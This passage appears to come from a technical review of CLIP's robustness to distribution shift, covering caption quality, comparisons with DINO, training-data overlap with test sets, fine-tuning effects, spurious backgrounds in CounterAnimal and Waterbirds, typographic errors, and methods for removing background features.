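The quality of the captions could explain part of this. Flickr users often write about something other than what the picture shows, whereas MSCOCO's captions describe the scene. One photograph of a rocking chair in ImageNet-Captions has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description that begins with somebody's mother leaving the building. Under the theory, text like that should not help much.

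The evidence from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions is limited. In the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained only a small network on top of frozen, pre-trained encoders. The contrastive models had lower accuracy on ordinary images, so their accuracy on shifted images was only about equal to that of the supervised models. For the experiment on contrast within a class, they trained the encoders from scratch, because removing that contrast had no clear effect in the smaller networks.

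The data explanation is more directly supported because changing the training images clearly improved robustness, while changing the captions on a fixed set of images did not. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train on the same large set of images twice, once with detailed captions and once with vague ones, and compare the robustness of the zero-shot classifiers.

### CLIP and DINO on the same images

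In *Data or Language Supervision* (October 2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without captions on a larger scale. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, using the same vision transformer, for 20 epochs each. Only CLIP received the captions. The table gives linear-probe accuracy.

| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
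| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

CLIP and DINO were similarly robust. On ImageNetV2, both lost about 13 points of accuracy. Neither did meaningfully better than predicted by the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models (52.8% for CLIP and 53.5% for DINO), so neither had any real effective robustness there. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO 6.1.

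Captions did help with fine distinctions. CLIP led by 20.6 points on car models and 9.3 on bird species, although not on flowers. Captions probably help because they often name the model or species, so training teaches the encoder to separate images that look alike. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of images that only one of the encoders treated as similar. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by text in the picture, and DINO by colour and visual style.

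The results agree with Fang and colleagues but do not refute the theory of Xue and colleagues. That theory concerns zero-shot classification, and it predicts that a linear probe loses the benefit because fitting one is a form of supervised learning. The two shifts were also mild. The comparison included no sketches, on which an encoder that groups images by style might do worse.

### Whether the test images were new to CLIP

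If CLIP's robustness comes mainly from diverse training data, CLIP may be good at classifying sketches because it trained on sketches. ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for a model trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, but it may not be one for a model trained on images from across the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million images with text, for close matches to the images in ImageNet-Sketch. They measured similarity by the cosine between the images' CLIP representations. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the sketches and in ImageNet's training set for 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates in LAION and 35% of those with no similar image there.

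This correlation does not show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, so the researchers removed such images and trained again. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that match was. The remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They used this method on a reduced LAION of 200 million images, with ImageNet's training set added.

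| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing the images closest to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points, but it was still about 31 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model. Close matches therefore account for roughly a seventh of CLIP's effective robustness on this test set.

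However, the method leaves many sketches in the training data. It removes a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test image, but it keeps sketches of other animals, from which CLIP could learn how drawings relate to photographs. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or as ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, using thresholds strict enough to give 98% precision on validation images.

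Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the reduced LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. In the version without close matches to any of the six test sets, they still made up at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images.

CLIP models trained only on 57 million natural images did noticeably worse on renditions, which suggests that much of CLIP's performance on renditions comes from training on other renditions. The experiment may underestimate this effect because the natural images were selected with 98% precision, so about a million of them could still be ambiguous or renditions.

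This is compatible with the conclusion that diverse data makes CLIP robust, but for sketches, the robustness means that CLIP can recognise a sketch of an object it has mostly seen in photographs, provided it has seen plenty of other sketches. By contrast, zero-shot CLIP reads some text in images well but got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right in OpenAI's tests, compared with 99.75% for humans. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover.

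Familiar styles explain less of CLIP's robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which contain ordinary photographs. LAION is not noticeably closer to these datasets than ImageNet is, and removing close matches from the training data did not reduce accuracy on ObjectNet. Greater variety in the training photographs, such as more viewpoints and settings, may help instead, but these experiments did not isolate its effect.

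### Comparing models with different training data

Part of CLIP's effective robustness may also come from measuring in-distribution accuracy only on ImageNet. To correct for this, Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023 adding a second in-distribution test set, made from web data. They labelled the web images by matching captions to ImageNet's class names, then held out a balanced sample for testing. They fitted the baseline to models trained on ImageNet, on web images and on mixtures of the two. Accuracy on both test sets usually predicted out-of-distribution accuracy better than accuracy on one alone, and the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

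Much of CLIP's accuracy on shifted images is therefore what one would expect from a model that does well on both ImageNet and web images. The method assumes that the two training sets are closer to each other than to the shifted test set. That assumption is doubtful for sketches, because LAION contains millions of renditions. A test set drawn from LAION would probably include some too, so controlling for accuracy on it would remove part of the benefit of training on them.

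### Why fine-tuning reduces the gain

Adapting CLIP to ImageNet reduces its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) studied CLIP models with several types of image encoder and found that fine-tuning on ImageNet made them less robust, though they kept a significant part of their robustness.

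A classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels can use any feature that predicts them, including features that work only on ImageNet's photographs. OpenAI compares this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers. Reliance on such features would explain why adding a classifier fitted to ImageNet made CLIP 9.2 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet but no more accurate on shifted images.

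Some of the lost robustness comes from how effective robustness is calculated. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, an extra 9.2 points on ImageNet raises the expected score on ImageNetV2 by about 10 points. A classifier that gained those 9.2 points while its ImageNetV2 accuracy stayed the same would lose about 10 points of effective robustness without becoming any worse. In the results that Liu and colleagues give, OpenAI's CLIP with a linear probe scored 79.5% on ImageNet and 68.9% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 68.0% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness was about 1 point, compared with about 6 for zero-shot CLIP.

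Updating the encoder carries a further risk, because it can damage features that the fine-tuning images do not exercise. Consider a linear encoder $B$ followed by a last layer $v$, with squared error on an image $x$ with label $y$. The gradient for the encoder is proportional to

$$(v\cdot Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Each step changes $B$ only along the directions present in the training images, so the features of images very different from these don't change. Meanwhile $v$ adapts to the altered features of the training images and no longer suits the unaltered features of the others.

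Probing before fine-tuning limits this damage. If $v$ starts at random, the error in brackets is large, so the first steps change the encoder a lot. Fitting $v$ first, with the encoder frozen, reduces both the error and the change to the encoder. Starting from CLIP's text vectors can have the same effect, since they already form a working last layer.

Weight averaging moves the fine-tuned model part of the way back to the zero-shot one. With zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, the final weights are

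$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If only the linear classifier has changed, this is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. In a deep network it is not, and the method works only if the weights between the two models also give accurate classifiers. That is more likely when fine-tuning started from $\theta_0$ and did not move far.

A third option is to fine-tune with CLIP's own contrastive loss, using captions made from the labels, such as "a photo of a cow". This trains the same comparison between images and text that zero-shot classification uses, and it needs no new last layer. But these captions contain no more information than the labels, and Fang and colleagues found that training on them from scratch gave no extra robustness. Any benefit therefore probably comes from preserving what CLIP already learned.

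Newer image-text encoders can be accurate on shifted images even when their classifier is fitted to ImageNet. In the linear-probe comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder both scored about 92% on ImageNet-R. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, did almost as well, which also suggests that captions are not essential for robustness when the training images are varied enough.

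## Background, text and other misleading cues in CLIP

Most of the shifted test sets on which CLIP does well were designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They may miss spurious features that CLIP learned from its own training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal test set to look for these features (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024).

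### CounterAnimal

The test uses photographs of ImageNet's animals from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. Unclear pictures were discarded, and each background was labelled by hand as snow, grass, water and so on. One CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M web collection, then classified the photographs. An animal stayed in the test if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Each animal's easy group contains its photographs on the background with the highest accuracy, and its hard group contains those on the background with the lowest. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

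The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

The table compares CLIP models with classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. In names such as ViT-B/32, the letter gives the size of the vision transformer (B, L or H, from smallest to largest) and the number gives the width of its image patches in pixels. DataComp and DFN are web datasets filtered more strictly than LAION.

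| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384-pixel images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
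| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group than on the easy group, and most had a larger gap between the two than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy group. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B both scored 85.0% on easy photographs, but the CLIP model scored 4.4 points lower than the ImageNet model on hard ones. Among the strongest models, the gaps for CLIP and ImageNet models are nearly the same, and a CLIP model has the smallest gap in the table.

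Larger CLIP models had smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind helped little, as ViT-B/16's gap was 20.9 points with LAION-400M and 20.0 with LAION-2B. Stricter filtering helped more. Gaps tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured effective robustness.

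### The model that chose the photographs

A test built from one model's mistakes will make that model score poorly, and perhaps similar models too. To check their procedure, Wang and colleagues built a second version of the test, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to select the easy and hard backgrounds.

| Model | Gap when CLIP chose | Gap when ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first version) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
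| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the second version) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

On the second version of CounterAnimal, the ImageNet models had the larger gaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that web data and ImageNet contain different spurious features. That seems right, but it also means that CounterAnimal cannot show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. OpenAI's two models lost about 14 to 17 points whichever model was used to choose the backgrounds.

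Some of the selection effect comes from the prompt's wording. The selection used a single template, "A photo of" followed by the class name. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 templates reduced the gap for the model used for selection from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

There is some direct evidence that the gaps reflect the training data. For each animal, Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches in LAION-5B, a larger web collection. The easy background was the more common one for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears, for instance, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. (A few of the counted backgrounds, such as the vulture's, do not match those in the test.)

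### How much of the gap comes from the background

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so they can differ in more than the background. A polar bear on grass might also be farther from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore removed the backgrounds. The researchers used a segmentation model to outline each object, turned everything else grey, cropped the image around the object and enlarged the crop. If the background caused the whole gap between the groups, removing it should close the gap.

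The gap remained for every model. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14 it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so the background may explain a little under half of that model's gap. This estimate is uncertain because cropping also makes small animals larger in the image. The procedure used the true label to decide which outlined object was the animal, but choosing the object without the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

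In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) instead looked for the part of each photograph that produced the error. Their method groups similar image patches into clusters, hides one cluster at a time from CLIP, and records how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. They attribute an error to the background if the most important regions lie mainly outside the animal.

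CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. On these figures, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused look-alikes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

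This method probably undercounts the background's influence. Suppose a jaguar's spots match "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and the surrounding grass makes CLIP choose "cheetah". The animal still contributes most of the similarity, so the method counts the error as a confusion between look-alikes, even though a different background would have prevented it.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that varies one property at a time. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. Further edits changed properties such as viewpoint and size, bringing the total to 396,000 images. They tested 18 CLIP variants, including SigLIP models. The last two columns of the table give the share of errors caused by the background.

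| Model | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, new viewpoint | Accuracy, changed size | Background share, new background | Background share, changed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
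| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378-pixel images | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Changing the viewpoint or size hurt performance far more than changing the background alone. Reducing an object's size also roughly doubled the background's share of the errors, probably because the background then fills more of the image. Larger models made fewer errors, but the background's share stayed about the same. Agarwal and colleagues credit curated training data with reducing reliance on the background, though for ViT-L/14 the shares with DataComp and OpenAI's data differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Smaller patches reduced the share more. Among DataComp models tested with changed object sizes, it was 50.7% for ViT-B/32 and 30.5% for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches.

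New backgrounds still lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs, although the editing itself may have made some objects harder to recognise. The Waterbirds dataset, which places cut-out birds on land and water backgrounds, gives clearer evidence. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP had an accuracy of 88.3% for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for the same birds on land.

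The claim that CLIP relies on backgrounds therefore still holds, as does the finding that stronger models lose less accuracy on the hard photographs. But the size of CounterAnimal's accuracy gap does not measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, because much of the gap remains even without any background.

### Does the contrastive loss offer any protection?

Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's loss gives no extra robustness to spurious features. Their theory uses the linear model of Xue and colleagues, in which cows usually stand on grass, but lets the background be more prominent than the animal. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the background feature, relative to an animal feature of average strength 1. The animal feature has variance $\sigma^2$, the background feature has variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the background matches the class with probability $p$, close to 1. Accuracy on animals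 with mismatched backgrounds is then at most about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With $\sigma = 1$ and very little variation in the background, the fraction is $(3-2\mu)/2$. At $\mu = 1$, this gives 69%, the same as in Xue and colleagues' example. Accuracy falls to 50% at $\mu = 1.5$, where the theorem begins to apply, and to 31% at $\mu = 2$.

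So the two theories are compatible. A prominent background can make contrastive training fail, but the theorem does not compare CLIP with supervised training, which might do even worse on the same data.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in three ways on ColoredCOCO, a dataset of objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each class has its own background colour 80% of the time. They then tested CLIP on images where the background colour belonged to a different class.

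| Encoder | Before fine-tuning | Captions naming the object | Captions naming the object and colour | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.2% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

All the fine-tuned models scored over 94% when the colours followed the training pattern. With mismatched colours, most did far worse than guessing (11%), so they were relying on colour. Captions did not consistently prevent this. Bleeker and colleagues found much the same when they added artificial identifiers to images and captions.

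However, neither kind of caption describes how one object differs from another of the same class. Xue and colleagues' theory is that CLIP's advantage comes from such descriptions, so ColoredCOCO does not test their main prediction. The models were also robust before fine-tuning, so they learned this shortcut from the fine-tuning data.

### Tracing predictions to components

Hiding parts of an image shows where CLIP finds evidence but not what kind of evidence it is. A patch containing a shop sign might matter for its colour or for the word printed on it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, look inside the representation instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

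$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Their dictionary has 30,000 directions, or components, and each image uses at most 64. The activation $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. To interpret a component, they look at the images that activate it most strongly.

They then estimate how much each component contributes to the similarity $y$ between the image and a class name, by multiplying its activation by the slope of $y$ with respect to that activation. Apart from a positive scaling factor, the contribution is approximately

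$$a_j\big[\cos(v_j,t) - y\cos(v_j,x)\big]$$

where $v_j$, $x$ and $t$ are the vectors of the component, image and text in CLIP's shared space. The second term corrects for the length of the image vector. If $y$ is 0.3, a component with a similarity of 0.1 to the text and 0.5 to the image has a bracket of 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.05. It points slightly towards the text but still lowers the score, because the rest of the image vector matches the text better. Deleting the components with the highest contributions reduced the similarity much faster than deleting components at random.

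To find errors, Dreyer and colleagues measured each component's average contribution on images of a class. They then looked at high-scoring images from other classes and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above that average. They inspected the flagged cases and sorted them into four types.

The table also shows the improvement from better prompts. The measure is AUROC, the probability that an image of the class scores higher than a misleading image.

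| Cause of the error | Cases | Change in AUROC with fuller class names and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual feature | 57 | −0.005 |

Better prompts helped with the first three types, which all involve words, but not with spurious visual features. Larger CLIP models did better overall.

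Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. CLIP's text-based classifier was more robust than these to spurious visual features, but much worse at handling ambiguous class names and text in images. A linear classifier learns the class "crane" from labelled pictures, so the word's ambiguity doesn't affect it.

The comparison has a selection problem like CounterAnimal's, because each classifier faced tests drawn partly from its own likely weaknesses. The linear classifiers learned from ImageNet's labels, and the tests of spurious features include 50 artefacts that other researchers had found in ImageNet. The tests of ambiguous names came from errors by CLIP's text-based classifier.

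### Why printed words mislead CLIP

CLIP can mistake a written word for the thing it names because it is trained to match images to captions. If a photograph shows a shop with "bakery" on its sign, the caption probably mentions a bakery. Reading the sign is an easy way to pick the right caption out of a large batch, so the contrastive loss rewards an encoder that can read. The loss does not separately reward distinguishing a bakery from the printed word "bakery".

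In zero-shot classification, the class names pass through the same text encoder that processed the captions in training. The image vector for a photograph of a dog beside a poster that reads "piano" can therefore lie close to the text vector for "piano". Recognising printed words was useful in training and becomes a shortcut only when the word does not name the main object. This ability is less useful for classifying ImageNet, because printed words rarely identify its classes.

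The components that Dreyer and colleagues found fit this explanation. Some responded to captions inside images, watermarks, the character "O" or "0", or car logos. Using a template such as "an image of a dog" instead of the bare class name raised AUROC on the typographic cases by 0.063, though with a standard error of 0.033. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short printed word matches a bare class name more closely than it matches a whole phrase.

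### Removing the background from the representation

Several fixes can be applied after a model is trained. The simplest is to mask the background before classification. Rubinstein and colleagues did this to raise the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, but they used the true label to select the bird. Without the label, accuracy reached only 86.8%, so finding the right object is now the harder part of the problem.

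Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, change the encoder so that it needs no mask when it classifies an image. They start from the observation that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. To measure this, they pasted random objects onto random backgrounds and computed

$$S = \cos(v_{\text{scene}},\, v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}})$$

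For ViT-B/16 encoders, the average $S$ was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a supervised ImageNet model and 0.66 for DINOv2. Interpreting these scores requires a baseline, because CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions. If every pair of images had a similarity of 0.5, $S$ would be 0.58 even without special additive structure.

The method has two steps:

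1. Paste one object onto many random backgrounds, average the resulting vectors and scale the average to length 1. The object's contribution stays the same in every vector, while the backgrounds average out to a constant that says nothing about the class. This average is the object's anchor.
2. Fine-tune the encoder to map the object to its anchor on any background, by minimising 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two.

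With a linear probe on the new features, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when every training bird had the matching background. The original CLIP model's zero-shot score was 51.3%. The 83.6% for OpenAI's model is not comparable, because that model was larger and its prompts named individual bird species. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups is impossible in this setting, since the training data has no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

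A control model trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels did worse on Waterbirds, so extra data does not explain the whole gain. However, the composites used birds and scenes from the same collections as Waterbirds, which makes this a favourable test. About 50 segmented objects were enough for near-peak results.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) is also about achieving group robustness without group labels. One concern behind the work is that tuning a whole image-text model takes a lot of computation and tends to make the model too specialised.

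### Damage to other features

Removing one feature can damage the rest of the representation. Zaazou and Thomas tested this by replacing the anchors with two random vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. The encoder still learned to ignore backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on composite images and only 11.7% on a task with real photographs. The anchors are needed to preserve the information about objects that CLIP already encodes.

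A feature can also be misleading in one part of an image and informative in another. Dreyer and colleagues found that a linear classifier for skin lesions, trained on the features of a medical CLIP model, treated a red background as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

After the classifier was retrained on image vectors that had each been shifted by a random amount along the direction for redness, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points. One of the red components now counted towards melanoma, which would be medically reasonable if that component responds to redness in the lesion itself. Deleting the component would have lost this information.

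*SwordBench* (2026) is a benchmark for side effects of this kind. It tests whether steering, which means editing a representation to strengthen or weaken one concept, is orthogonal, meaning that it leaves other concepts unchanged. One of its datasets is CounterAnimal, with the usual backgrounds used for training and validation and the unusual ones for testing. The gap persists after the backgrounds are removed, so an edit could remove all background information without harming anything else and still leave accuracy several points lower on the test photographs.
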